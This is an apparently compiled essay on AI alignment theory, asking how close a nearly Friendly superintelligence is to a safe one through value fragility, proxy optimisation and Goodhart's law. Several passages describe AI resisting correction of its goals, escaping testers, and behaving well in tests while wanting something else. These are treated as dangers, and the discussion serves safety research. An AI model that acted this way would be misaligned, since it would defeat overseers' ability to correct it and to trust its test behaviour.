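# How close a 95 percent friendly AI is to a safe one

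## The question, and what "95 percent friendly" could mean

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose goals lead it to act for the benefit of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The capital F marks a technical sense, in which an AI can be rude and still be Friendly if its actions leave people better off. Most writing on the subject concerns superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of reasoning, planning and invention. Suppose a developer has designed a superintelligence whose values are almost what humans would want. How much of the benefit would the design deliver? Could the small shortfall ruin everything? Should the developer launch it or keep refining it?

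### Goals and optimisation

A utility function scores every possible outcome so that an agent can pick the highest-scoring one it can reach. It can reward anything. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel argued over a machine that would get its highest score by reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel, who designs AI systems, called this a stupid goal. Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI, replied that it is stupid only to someone with other goals. Both men had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are, and by that definition the Mickey Mouse machine could be brilliant. Goertzel suspected that a real system of that intelligence would drift away from such a silly goal, though he admitted he had no rigorous argument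 for this.

Nobody knows how to write down human values in full, so a developer can only install a proxy, a scoring rule that the AI pursues in place of the true values the rule was meant to capture. How much the difference matters depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how many options an agent searches and how far it pushes towards the highest score. An AI comparing millions of plans for the world's industry applies far more of this pressure than a person choosing between three restaurants.

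In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel challenges this picture by comparing people who see a superhuman mind as an optimiser to a dog that sees a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog's view is accurate but leaves out most of what the human is doing. If Goertzel is right, we may learn little about such a mind from arguments built on utility functions. People in the debate still usually use utility functions because they make it possible to state precisely what it means for values to be slightly wrong.

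### Why early writers expected a single launch

An AI that matched its makers at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same again, faster. Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon called this an intelligence explosion. In a discussion with Muehlhauser, Goertzel agreed with their main claims. These were that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then quite likely follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

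Speed alone would not make a launch final, since the makers of a fast machine might still be able to correct it. The further worry was that the machine would resist correction. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) disagreed about this in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Muehlhauser quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that an agent has a reason to prevent anyone from altering its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake), because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, answered that the goals of any adaptive system change with its experience, whatever goals its designers gave it at the start.

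A participant in *How much friendliness is enough*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, summed up Yudkowsky's programme as two problems. The first is to formalise a utility function whose fulfilment would be good. The second is to build the AI so that, with mathematical certainty, it keeps the same goals through many cycles of self-improvement. A developer who solved 95 percent of the first problem and all of the second would make the remaining errors permanent, because a guarantee that the AI keeps its goals also preserves any mistakes in them.

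Ordinary engineers would find the mistakes by testing. Several commenters on Muehlhauser and Wang doubted this would work, and one warned that with a self-improving AI "running a test can turn to deploying". The same commenter imagined monkeys who keep a man in a cave and bring him objects from the jungle so that he can make them better food and toys. They threaten him whenever he walks towards the entrance, but they see no danger when he sits quietly at the back, building a machine gun from the spare parts.

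Other readers were less worried. One thought society would remain much stronger than any escaped program, just as it is much stronger than escaped criminals. Another suggested working out how long a given program on a given computer would need to overtake its testers, and switching it off well before then. The objection was that learning comes in jumps, so half an hour might be enough for an exceptional program even if the average one needs far longer.

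The puzzle that follows assumes a single launch, which Goertzel and Wang did not picture. Goertzel expected his own system, OpenCog, to begin as a childlike mind that people would have to educate. Wang thought researchers would learn how to raise safe machines by "interacting with baby AGIs" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities). If they are right, developers will get many chances to find and fix the last few percent, and the question of an almost Friendly design becomes much less urgent.

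### The launch puzzle

Muehlhauser's dialogues with Goertzel and Wang were part of a series of interviews he published in 2012. He and Goertzel agreed at the outset that AGI was likely within the century, that it could threaten human existence or be the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and that a good result would take careful effort. But Goertzel rejected what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone.

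A commenter on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang thought Goertzel's real point was that Yudkowsky and the Institute "overestimate the badness of (mere) 95% success". On this reading, the target was somewhat narrow, but less narrow than they claimed. The commenter then posed a hypothetical in which Goertzel is a month away from launching an AI that is 80 percent Friendly. Yudkowsky has a 95 percent Friendly design ready to go, and believes he can improve it to 97 percent within one month and 100 percent within two. The commenter asked what Yudkowsky should do, and what he would do given his current beliefs.

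The direct replies were about the commenter's other suggestion, that a Friendly AI might need experiments with toy models before its launch. None of them addressed the puzzle.

It was reasonable to cast Yudkowsky as someone with a finger on the button. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a discussion with the Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". In the thread on how much friendliness is enough, one participant similarly argued that nobody can enforce a worldwide ban on unsafe AI, so it is better to build a powerful Friendly AI before anybody else builds an unfriendly one.

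The commenter chose the dates well, since the 97 percent design would be ready about when Goertzel launches and the perfect one would come a month too late. The commenter also assumes that the first launch settles the future, that both designs can be measured on one scale, and that Yudkowsky can tell where his own design falls on it. Most importantly, the commenter did not say what the percentages measure.

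### Five readings of "95 percent"

The meaning of "95 percent friendly" depends on what counts as 100 percent. For Muehlhauser, it was an AI that pursues what people would value "if we knew more, were more the people we wish we were". Wang doubted that such a specification could exist, since human beings rarely reach consensus on anything. Participants in *How much friendliness is enough* also disagreed about how high the standard should be. One asked whether an AI that designs a more efficient aeroplane needs to understand that humans don't like to be bored. Another replied that the goal is an agent people can trust to build the future on its own, because an AI that merely refrains from killing people would do nothing to prevent somebody else's unsafe AI. The launch puzzle makes sense only if 100 percent means this higher standard, and even then "95 percent" has at least five meanings.

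"95 percent friendly" could mean coverage, the share of human values that the design includes. If human values had twenty parts (health, friendship, freedom and so on), a design with nineteen of them would score 95 percent. The score depends on how we divide values into parts. If the missing part is freedom, and we split it into freedom of speech, of movement and of worship, the same design has nineteen parts out of twenty-two, or 86 percent.

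The phrase could also mean the probability that a launch turns out well. A 95 percent friendly design would then have a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. The future it leads to may be excellent or ruined, and need not be 95 percent good.

A developer with a working prototype would more naturally take "95 percent friendly" to be a pass rate, meaning that the system behaved acceptably in 950 of 1,000 test situations. That rate depends on which situations the developer thought to include. It also combines failures caused by wrong goals with failures caused by ignorance. Wang pointed out to Muehlhauser that a system whose goals are exactly right can still do damage when it meets something new, because it doesn't know enough.

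Mathematically, "95 percent friendly" could describe the distance between the proxy and the true values. One simple measure, among many, is how often the two rank outcomes in the same order, across all possible pairs of outcomes.

The remaining reading is realised value, the share of the attainable good that the AI brings about:

realised value = (value of the outcome the AI chooses − value of the baseline) ÷ (value of the best attainable outcome − value of the baseline)

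Here the score measures how good a future is by true human values, and the proxy matters only because it determines what the AI chooses. The score also depends on the baseline we choose. If the baseline is a future with nothing of value in it, such as one in which humanity is extinct, then 100 percent is the best future within reach, zero is as bad as extinction, and a negative score is worse than extinction.

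A design can be 95 percent friendly on one of these readings and 0 percent on another. Suppose an AI can bring about any one of forty outcomes, the worst of which is human extinction. Its proxy ranks the other thirty-nine in the right order but puts extinction at the top instead of the bottom. Forty outcomes make 780 pairs, and the proxy gets 39 of them, or 5 percent, wrong, so the design is 95 percent right by the pair-counting measure. But the AI chooses the outcome its proxy ranks highest, which is extinction, so the realised value is zero.

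A proxy with the reverse mistake puts the best outcome at the bottom and ranks everything else correctly. It again gets 39 pairs wrong and scores 95 percent, but this AI picks the second-best of the forty outcomes, which may be almost as good as the best. The score counts the errors but doesn't show where they are in the ranking, and errors at the top matter a great deal for an agent that always picks its top-ranked outcome.

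Coverage, pass rate and distance describe a design, while odds and realised value describe what happens after someone launches it. The commenter's remark about "mere" 95 percent success must concern a measure of the design, since a future with 95 percent of the attainable value falls short by 5 percent by definition, leaving nothing to overestimate. Goertzel and the Institute disagreed about how measures of the design translate into measures of the outcome.

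### Three possible curves

People who argue about nearly Friendly AI disagree about the shape of the curve that plots realised value against how close the design is to a Friendly one, by whichever design measure one prefers.

On the graded view, results worsen roughly in proportion to the shortfall, so the curve is close to a straight diagonal. On the threshold view, a design is worth almost nothing until its values are right to within some small margin, so the curve stays near zero and then jumps. Muehlhauser leaned this way in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, where he called what humans want "complex and fragile" and expected that a superhuman AI would almost certainly optimise for something else. On the near-miss view, an almost right design can be worse than one that misses completely. An AI with no interest in people might wipe them out, while one that nearly shares their values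 might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. The curve then dips below zero shortly before the end and climbs steeply to 100.

The commenter's version of Goertzel does not sit neatly on any of these. A target that is "somewhat narrow" could mean a slope, or it could mean a threshold with a generous margin, and the two give different advice. Here are the puzzle's four designs under each view, with invented figures for realised value that serve only to show the shapes:

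| Closeness of the design | Graded | Threshold, margin of 4 points | Threshold, margin of 1 point | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| 97 | 97 | 100 | 0 | −60 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the graded column is right, Yudkowsky's first month of extra work adds two points. If safety instead depends on a threshold with a margin of four points, that month is enough to make the design safe. With a margin of one point, it makes no difference unless he also gets a second month. If the near-miss column is right, his 95 percent design is more dangerous than Goertzel's 80 percent one, and a month of improvement makes it more dangerous still.

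## The narrow-target argument and the first objections to it

Most of the support for the threshold view comes from the narrow-target argument, which holds that only a tiny set of goal systems leads to a good future, so a system that falls just outside that set still fails to produce one. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in a 2009 essay on the fragility of value. He claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He said he was only stating the conclusion, because a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of the blog posts he had written by then.

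### The premises

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) split the argument into separate factual claims. One of these, the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goals, with the Mickey Mouse machine as an example.

The complexity thesis is that human values cannot be described briefly, even after people have thought them through and resolved the inconsistencies. MIRI stated this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. If no short program can capture what people want, a short instruction to an AI will leave some of it out. MIRI's example was an AI that has the final goal of making people happy and so would turn their pleasure centres up to the maximum.

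Yudkowsky had made the same point to AI researchers in a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He observed that people who first hear of the problem often propose a simple design for solving it. He thought the problem could be solved, but only by an AI that learns human values in detail. In a longer version of the paper, he explained why simple designs look adequate to their proposers. When we imagine carrying out an instruction, we consider only plans we would find acceptable, so we never notice the terrible ones it also allows. The online introduction *Value is complex and fragile* illustrates this with an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever its owner wishes for. Someone who wishes for their mother to be outside a burning building won't think to add that the pump shouldn't get her out by blowing up the building.

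Complexity makes it likely that a developer will leave something out. The fragility thesis concerns what happens next. Getting a goal system 90 percent right does not give you 90 percent of the value, according to MIRI, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's telephone number does not connect you to somebody 90 percent similar to him. MIRI concluded that Friendly AI is "more like a satisficing threshold" than something developers improve 10 percent at a time. (To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough.)

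MIRI's other two theses are about power. One is the intelligence explosion, and the other is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire matter and energy, so an AI could use up everything people depend on without disliking them.

Together, the premises describe an error that nobody corrects. The developer leaves something out of the AI's goals, and the omission ruins the result. The AI protects its goals for the reason Bostrom gave, and humans no longer have the power to add the missing part.

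### Futures with one value missing

Yudkowsky's evidence for fragility is a set of thought experiments. In the 2009 essay he imagined a mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it has the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without doing either. A third has every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so it can't enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether this last mind is possible.

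He thought some omissions would do less damage than this. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss, even one at a time, would destroy most of the future's expected value. He added that if an alien species had evolved only those values, humans might want to be its friends. This claim is weaker than the telephone number analogy implies, since every digit of a telephone number matters equally.

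The difference matters for a design that is 95 percent friendly in the sense of coverage. If human values have twenty parts, only Yudkowsky's three are critical, and the design lacks one part chosen at random, it has a 15 percent chance of lacking a critical one. In practice the chance could be higher, because developers are most likely to forget what they take for granted, and few people would think to write down that somebody should be conscious.

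Boredom is the most disputed of the three. One reader of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the longer version of the 2011 paper, argued that an efficient mind would avoid repetition anyway, because exploring is useful. Expanding through a galaxy, for instance, would give it new things to try for a very long time. Yudkowsky had already answered in the 2009 essay that such a mind explores only while exploring is useful, then keeps repeating the best thing it has found.

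A critic of the essay looked at animals instead. Parrots, dogs and humans get bored, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't, and the animals that do are mostly those that have to learn in order to survive. The critic concluded that minds that have to compete in a changing world will keep something like boredom. That may be right, but it doesn't help much with the launch puzzle, where the first AI to launch settles the future and has no competitors left.

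Another critic liked the repetitive future. If an AI removed their capacity for boredom and then replayed a peak experience for millions of years, they would consider that a good outcome, and the only loss they would see is whatever better future it displaced. Measured by realised value, with extinction as the baseline, this critic would score that future well above zero. Yudkowsky would put it close to zero, because he compares it with everything else the universe could have held. They disagree about the value of variety, and no fact about AI would settle that.

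### Rare targets and bad neighbours

The narrow-target argument contains two claims that people often run together:

- **Rarity:** good goal systems are a tiny fraction of all possible goal systems.
- **Bad neighbours:** goal systems very close to a good one still lead to bad futures.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a random AI is highly unlikely to pursue human values, and a poorly constructed one might turn people into "blobs of perpetual orgasm". The two claims appear within a few lines of each other.

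A telephone number has both properties. Only one of the ten billion ten-digit strings reaches Yudkowsky, and none of the ninety strings that differ from it in a single digit do.

But points near a rare target can also be good enough. Suppose a square region 100 kilometres on each side is divided into one-metre squares. There are again ten billion squares, and ten digits identify each one, five for how far east it lies and five for how far north. You want to meet a friend in one of these squares, and you will see her if you get within 100 metres. If you choose a square at random, your chance of succeeding is about three in a million. If you have her coordinates with one digit wrong, whether you find her depends on which digit it is. An error in either of the last two digits of a coordinate, which make up four of the ten digits, puts you at most 90 metres away, so you will still find her. An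 error in the first digit of a coordinate puts you at least 10 kilometres away.

The rarity of good designs is therefore no evidence that the designs near them are bad. A 95 percent design is by assumption close to the target, so only the claim about nearby designs matters for it. If values are like map coordinates, we would need to know which digit the developer got wrong to judge the result. Yudkowsky's short list of critical values fits the comparison with map coordinates better than the one with a telephone number.

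Much of the early writing supports only the claim that safe goals are rare. A critic on a discussion forum made this complaint about the 2011 paper, which argues against simple formulas for a good outcome. The critic pointed out that a simple formula is a gross error, and that its failure does not show that a slight error would be catastrophic. A reader of the longer version went further and called simple goal systems a straw man, since hardly anybody still believed they would work.

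The same forum critic offered a counterexample to the claim about neighbours. The critic wrote that their best friend's values differ slightly from their own, but that things would probably turn out well if the friend became superintelligent. Do the friend's values match the critic's by 90 percent or 99.9 percent, and do they pass the threshold?

A reply can draw on *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note there that humans "invisibly share an enormous reef of values". Two friends who quarrel about politics may agree on nearly everything in a full description of their values, so their match could be far closer than 99.9 percent. Still, the example does show that the target has some width. No two people have identical values, and if every deviation were fatal, each person's ideal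 future would be worthless to everyone else.

### Goertzel on random minds

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel complained that he couldn't find a clear statement of the narrow-target argument anywhere, so he wrote his own. In his version, someone builds an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design, and it probably improves itself to a superhuman level very quickly. The resulting mind is one of the vast majority of possible minds, which do not fit human values well enough to keep people happy or even keep them around. Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

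Goertzel found it plausible that a mind drawn at random would be unfriendly. But in his exchange with Muehlhauser he repeated his reply that this is irrelevant, because "nobody is advocating building a random mind". Developers choose their designs and would educate their systems. A defender of the 2009 essay had compared hopeful developers to someone holding a randomly chosen lottery ticket, because they have a small target in a big space and poor aim. Goertzel argues that their aim need not be poor, and that good aim can hit a small target.

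This answers the claim about rarity. Goertzel had less to offer against the claim about neighbours. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in a blog post, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he doubted that human value is "particularly fragile", because it has evolved over time and already takes several forms.

One LessWrong commenter argued that Goertzel could be right about an enormously powerful AI that optimises a fixed goal only if one of two things were true. Either human values are an attractor, so that an AI with roughly similar goals would move towards them before its goals became fixed, or acceptable values fill a large region and any point inside it will do. The commenter thought that both had to be taken on faith until people understood AI goals better.

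The variety of human cultures is some evidence that the target region is large, but the evidence is limited because all those cultures run on human brains and none has ever had the power to get exactly what it wanted.

Hanson was also relaxed about changing values, for a different reason. He expected competition to produce descendants whose values differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors', and he called this acceptable if not ideal. Yudkowsky had written in 2009 that he too would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand. He thought this would happen only if those beings had developed from human values by steps that count as improvements by human values.

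### The phone book

A participant in the forum discussion of the best friend proposed a different telephone comparison. If you lose one digit of a phone number, you can't reach the person at all, but if you lose one number from your phone book, you can still call everyone else in it. People have many fairly independent values, such as fishing, snorkelling and looking at clouds. They often stop caring about one of them and remain almost the same person.

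In the phone book comparison, total value is a sum, so a design with nineteen of twenty equally important values gets 95 percent of it. The total is closer to a product in the phone number comparison, where a single value at zero reduces it to zero.

Human values seem to include some that could be lost without affecting the rest and some that the rest depend on. Snorkelling is of the first kind. Consciousness is closer to the second, because fishing, friendship and music all lose their worth if nobody experiences them. Boredom also affects the other values, since it determines how people pursue them. The participant's examples are all hobbies, while Yudkowsky's are nearly all things that hobbies depend on, so each chose cases that suited their own view.

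Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute that the entries are independent. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI's preferences would interact and distort one another. They draw an analogy to conservation. People want to preserve nature, but many would also like to get rid of the parasites that cause animals agony, so a technologically mature humanity would probably edit nature instead of leaving it alone. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit them.

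The phone-book comparison also works only if the loss is limited to the missing entry. A person who loses interest in coral reefs stops visiting them, but an AI with no interest in reefs and plans for the whole ocean might destroy them for a tiny gain in something it does care about.

### Learned faces

Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, questioned the source of error in these thought experiments, in which somebody writes down human values and forgets an item such as boredom or consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face in words and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces doesn't make this kind of mistake. The faces it generates are imperfect, but most look very much like faces. Similarly, a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples should come much closer to it than a philosopher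 who tries to list its parts.

She added that even the list might be better than people assume. The usual examples of failure come from a writer who has spent an hour imagining how someone else might go wrong, whereas a hundred people working for a hundred years to describe everything that could go wrong might get quite close. She agreed that neither method would capture human values exactly, but she saw no proof that we would lose everything because of a small remaining error. The result might be a wondrous utopia that is somewhat worse than the best one imaginable.

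Grace's argument is a serious problem for using the 2009 cases as evidence. The argument for fragility relied heavily on errors of omission, which are only one kind of error. If learned values are slightly wrong throughout but not badly wrong anywhere, we can learn little about them from the thought experiments.

One reader replied that faces are a poor comparison, because an agent that maximises a score would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. A face generator only has to produce typical faces, but an AI that searches for the highest-scoring future might find a very unusual one that no example covered and that its model gets wrong. Grace's comparison is therefore stronger for an AI that imitates good outcomes than for one that pushes hard towards an extreme.

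She also doubted the argument's assumption that an AI takes over abruptly and keeps its values forever. If people could keep modifying the AI, the question would be whether they could correct its errors faster than it gained influence.

### Knowing human values and pursuing them

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, had learned something like human values, since it could judge outcomes roughly as people do. He thought this should change how people see the narrow-target argument.

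A commenter summarised the case with a thought experiment, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. Someone who learned in 2000 that a hundred-line computer program perfectly specifies human values would conclude that those values are not so complex, and that developers could train an AI to pursue whatever the program scores highly. In the summary, developers had a rougher version of that program in 2023, somewhere among the billions of numbers in GPT-4. It captured human values about as well as a person at the 85th percentile understands them.

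Barnett said his main point was that developers now have an explicit representation of human values that takes little compute to run, not that those values are simple. They can use it to give an AI feedback during training, so they no longer have to depend on crude proxies that obviously leave things out.

One participant replied that Yudkowsky's view had never ruled this out. Yudkowsky had traced human values to evolution and the human genome, and GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome, so it had plenty of room for those values. The participant still counted Barnett's observation as good news, because in 2007 nobody knew whether people could extract human values into a usable form with safe tools, and by 2023 it looked possible.

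Barnett's critics answered that an AI can know what people value without pursuing it. *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, an earlier LessWrong essay, argued that a superintelligence will understand what its programmers meant but will act on that understanding only if they built it to care. The summary that Barnett accepted also leaves this problem open, because training an AI on the hundred-line program might produce one that wants something else that happens to earn high scores from the program during training.

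The critics are right that knowledge of human values is not enough, but it does improve the developer's aim and make it much less likely that something as basic as consciousness is left out. We can't learn from it whether values that narrowly miss the target would still be good. A judge at the 85th percentile makes mistakes, and a powerful AI that pursued that judge's verdicts would act on those mistakes.

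A reader of *The genie knows, but doesn't care* wondered whether the narrow target would matter if nobody used the first AI to decide the future. An AI that approximately cares about its user's intentions and doesn't improve itself too quickly might be safe enough to help people design a better one. A 95 percent design could then be a useful assistant, even if putting it in charge would be disastrous.

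### Pointing at values instead of listing them

MIRI never concluded that developers must write down every human value correctly. In 2013 it proposed indirect normativity, Bostrom's term for building an AI that studies people and works out what they would value on reflection. MIRI hoped that two projects that did this properly would get about equally good results, even if one had researchers who were 20 percent kinder. The AI would be studying humanity, so the researchers' own faults would have little effect.

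This makes a design tolerant of some errors but not others. If the researchers forget to mention friendship, the AI can still discover it. If they define "people" as only those alive on the launch date, the AI will study the wrong group, and learning more about that group won't fix the mistake. A developer whose design is 95 percent right would therefore want to know whether the remaining 5 percent is in the list or in the pointer.

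Yudkowsky and Soares took a similar position in 2025. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on their book's website, they answer no. They say that an AI's values don't have to be perfect to give excellent results, and that builders who really understood what they were doing could in principle give a design some tolerance for error. They add that developers don't need to identify and weigh every human desire, because an AI that truly wanted to "do what we mean" could work out the rest. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's training methods can produce such an AI, since developers grow these systems without understanding what goes on inside them.

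The pair still use the old example of an AI that values everything good except novelty and so repeats the same best day forever, but they do not find it plausible. They think engineers who could install every other human value would almost certainly also be able to keep the AI from acting until they had finished. On this view the launch puzzle describes an unlikely situation, because developers who could reach 95 percent could probably also keep the design under control for another two months, unless a rival like Goertzel left them less time.

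Yudkowsky and Soares expect the partial alignment of real AIs to be much less humane than it might look. An AI might acquire drives resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve, which people might mistake for humane ones. At superintelligence it might then pursue its odd version of curiosity without any consciousness, and keep a version of humanity that it had altered to suit itself. They conclude that "barely missing the target is likely to result in a catastrophically bad outcome", and support this by describing many ways in which a partly humane AI could go wrong. These examples show that some near misses would be bad, but not what share of them would be, which is what matters to a developer deciding whether to launch.

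Their warning about measurement is easier to defend. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice. It may have behaved well in tests because that was the best way to get what it wanted there, and it may want something else entirely once it has the power to reshape the world.

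## How strong optimisation magnifies an error in values

Grace's doubts set off a long argument about whether value is fragile. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who reviewed the argument, thought that many of the participants were talking about different things. Turner treats fragility as how much worse the outcome becomes for people when one thing, such as the AI's goals, changes and everything else stays fixed. The fixed conditions include how hard the AI optimises and whether anybody can correct it, so the same flaw could be ruinous in one machine and harmless in another. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take over quickly will therefore call value fragile, while someone who expects many partly aligned systems to spread slowly will not, even if the two agree completely about what humans value.

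John Wentworth, another AI researcher, preferred to ask under which measure of distance a small error in values ruins the outcome, rather than focus on the AI's behaviour. Two sets of values may look almost identical to a person but be far apart in a neural network's representation of them. Wentworth suggested that in a sudden takeover, the distance that matters probably depends on which outcomes the AI treats as similar. In a world of AI-run companies, it might depend on which outcomes are equally profitable.

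Both points apply when "95 percent friendly" means a distance between the proxy and the true values. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the distance one picks.

### An error that is small everywhere

Write V for an outcome's true value and U for its proxy score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e points. Let b be the outcome with the highest true value, and c the one the AI chooses because it has the highest proxy score. Then:

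- V(c) ≥ U(c) − e, because the proxy overrates c by at most e.
- U(c) ≥ U(b), because the AI chose c over b.
- U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because the proxy underrates b by at most e.

Together these give V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2e.

The graded view is right if a proxy's error is measured by the most it ever misjudges an outcome. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best attainable future scores 100, an AI optimising a proxy that is never off by more than 2.5 points produces a future worth at least 95. This holds however powerful the AI is, because the derivation doesn't depend on how many options it searches. Turner cited the same bound for an agent that collects value over time, which loses at most twice the proxy's largest error per step.

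The guarantee holds only if the proxy is accurate about every outcome the AI could bring about, including those no human has imagined. One bad score is enough to break it, and a developer can't rule that out by checking a sample of outcomes.

### An error in a small share of cases

Suppose an AI rates a million options using a proxy for their true value. The proxy is exactly right for 950,000 of them, or 95 percent, and their values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other 50,000 are worthless, but the proxy rates them above all the rest. An AI that chose at random would avoid the worthless options 95 percent of the time, while an AI that chose the highest-rated of the million would pick a worthless one every time.

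Between these extremes, the AI might look at a few options at random and take whichever has the highest proxy score:

| Options examined | Chance of avoiding a flawed option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 48 |
| 4 | 81% | 65 |
| 10 | 60% | 54 |
| 50 | 8% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| All | 0% | 0 |

A little optimisation helps, because the best of four options is usually better than the first one the AI finds. But each extra option it considers raises the chance that one of them is flawed, and the AI always chooses a flawed option if it finds one. Beyond four options, the losses outweigh the gains.

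A more accurate proxy only delays the point at which the AI is likely to pick a flawed option. At 95 percent accuracy, the AI is more likely than not to pick one once it examines 14 options. At 97 percent, that threshold rises to 23. In the launch puzzle, Yudkowsky's first month of extra work would achieve only that increase, which doesn't help with an AI that compares millions of plans.

The example is constructed so that every mistake is at the top of the ranking. If the same 50,000 flawed options were scattered evenly through the ranking, the AI's first choice would be flawed only one time in twenty, however many options it searched. The danger therefore depends largely on whether a real proxy's mistakes tend to be near the top.

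### Goodhart's law

There is a general reason to expect strong optimisation to magnify an error in values, and economists knew it long before AI researchers took an interest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

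One cause is selection. An exam score reflects both ability and luck. If a university admits everyone who scores above average, most of its students will be capable. If it admits only the top scorer out of a hundred thousand, that person is probably capable too, but was almost certainly also lucky, so the score overstates their ability. Picking the highest score selects for favourable errors as well as real quality, and searching through more candidates finds larger errors.

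A measure can also stop working at the extremes. A clinic for starving children can safely use weight gain as its measure of health, but it would make the children ill if it pushed their weight as high as possible. The clinic could not learn this from its records, because they cover only children for whom gaining weight was good.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The threshold and near-miss views both depend on something like the strong form.

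### How small an error can be fatal

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) worked out how strict several idealised tests of a proxy's accuracy must be to exclude every catastrophic proxy. They called a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever optimisation method the AI uses. Their simplest world has a finite number of states, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the proxy and the true values disagree.

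If people rate no state as perfect, one wrong score in a proxy for their ratings can be enough to make an AI choose the worst state. The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains. People give 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two cases where only one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. A proxy could match the first three scores but give the crash 1.0. An AI that maximises this proxy would crash the trains, even though the proxy is right about three of the four states.

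If people rate some states as perfect, the test can be looser. Those states have the highest possible score, so a catastrophic proxy must underrate every one of them and overrate a terrible state. In a world of a million states, a proxy that is right about 95 percent of them can be catastrophic only if fewer than 50,000 states are perfect. That gives some support to people who think the target is large. But a proxy that rates a terrible state equal to a perfect one doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic, and the outcome then depends on how the AI breaks the tie.

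In a world with a continuous range of states, no test of this kind is strict enough. Adding a thin, tall enough spike to the true values at the worst state makes that state the top-rated one. A thinner spike affects fewer states, so some spike will pass any test that allows any disagreement at all, and a strong enough optimiser will still find it.

This proves that every good goal system has some bad ones close to it, but it doesn't establish how likely a developer is to end up with one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They call their spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. To estimate the odds, they would need to know how probable each proxy is. One could assume that training favours simple functions, but the odds of catastrophe would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity,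 and one could make them as high or as low as one likes by choosing a different language.

### Leaving something out when resources are limited

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a more ordinary mistake, a proxy that omits something people care about. In their model, people always prefer more of each of the world's attributes, but resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rewards only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world until the proxy score is as high as it can get.

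Their first theorem is that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards, and raise its score, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. The system optimises a proxy that includes only two of them. In the simulation, true value rose at first, then levelled off and fell, whichever two the designers chose. How far it falls depends on how low the two omitted attributes can go.

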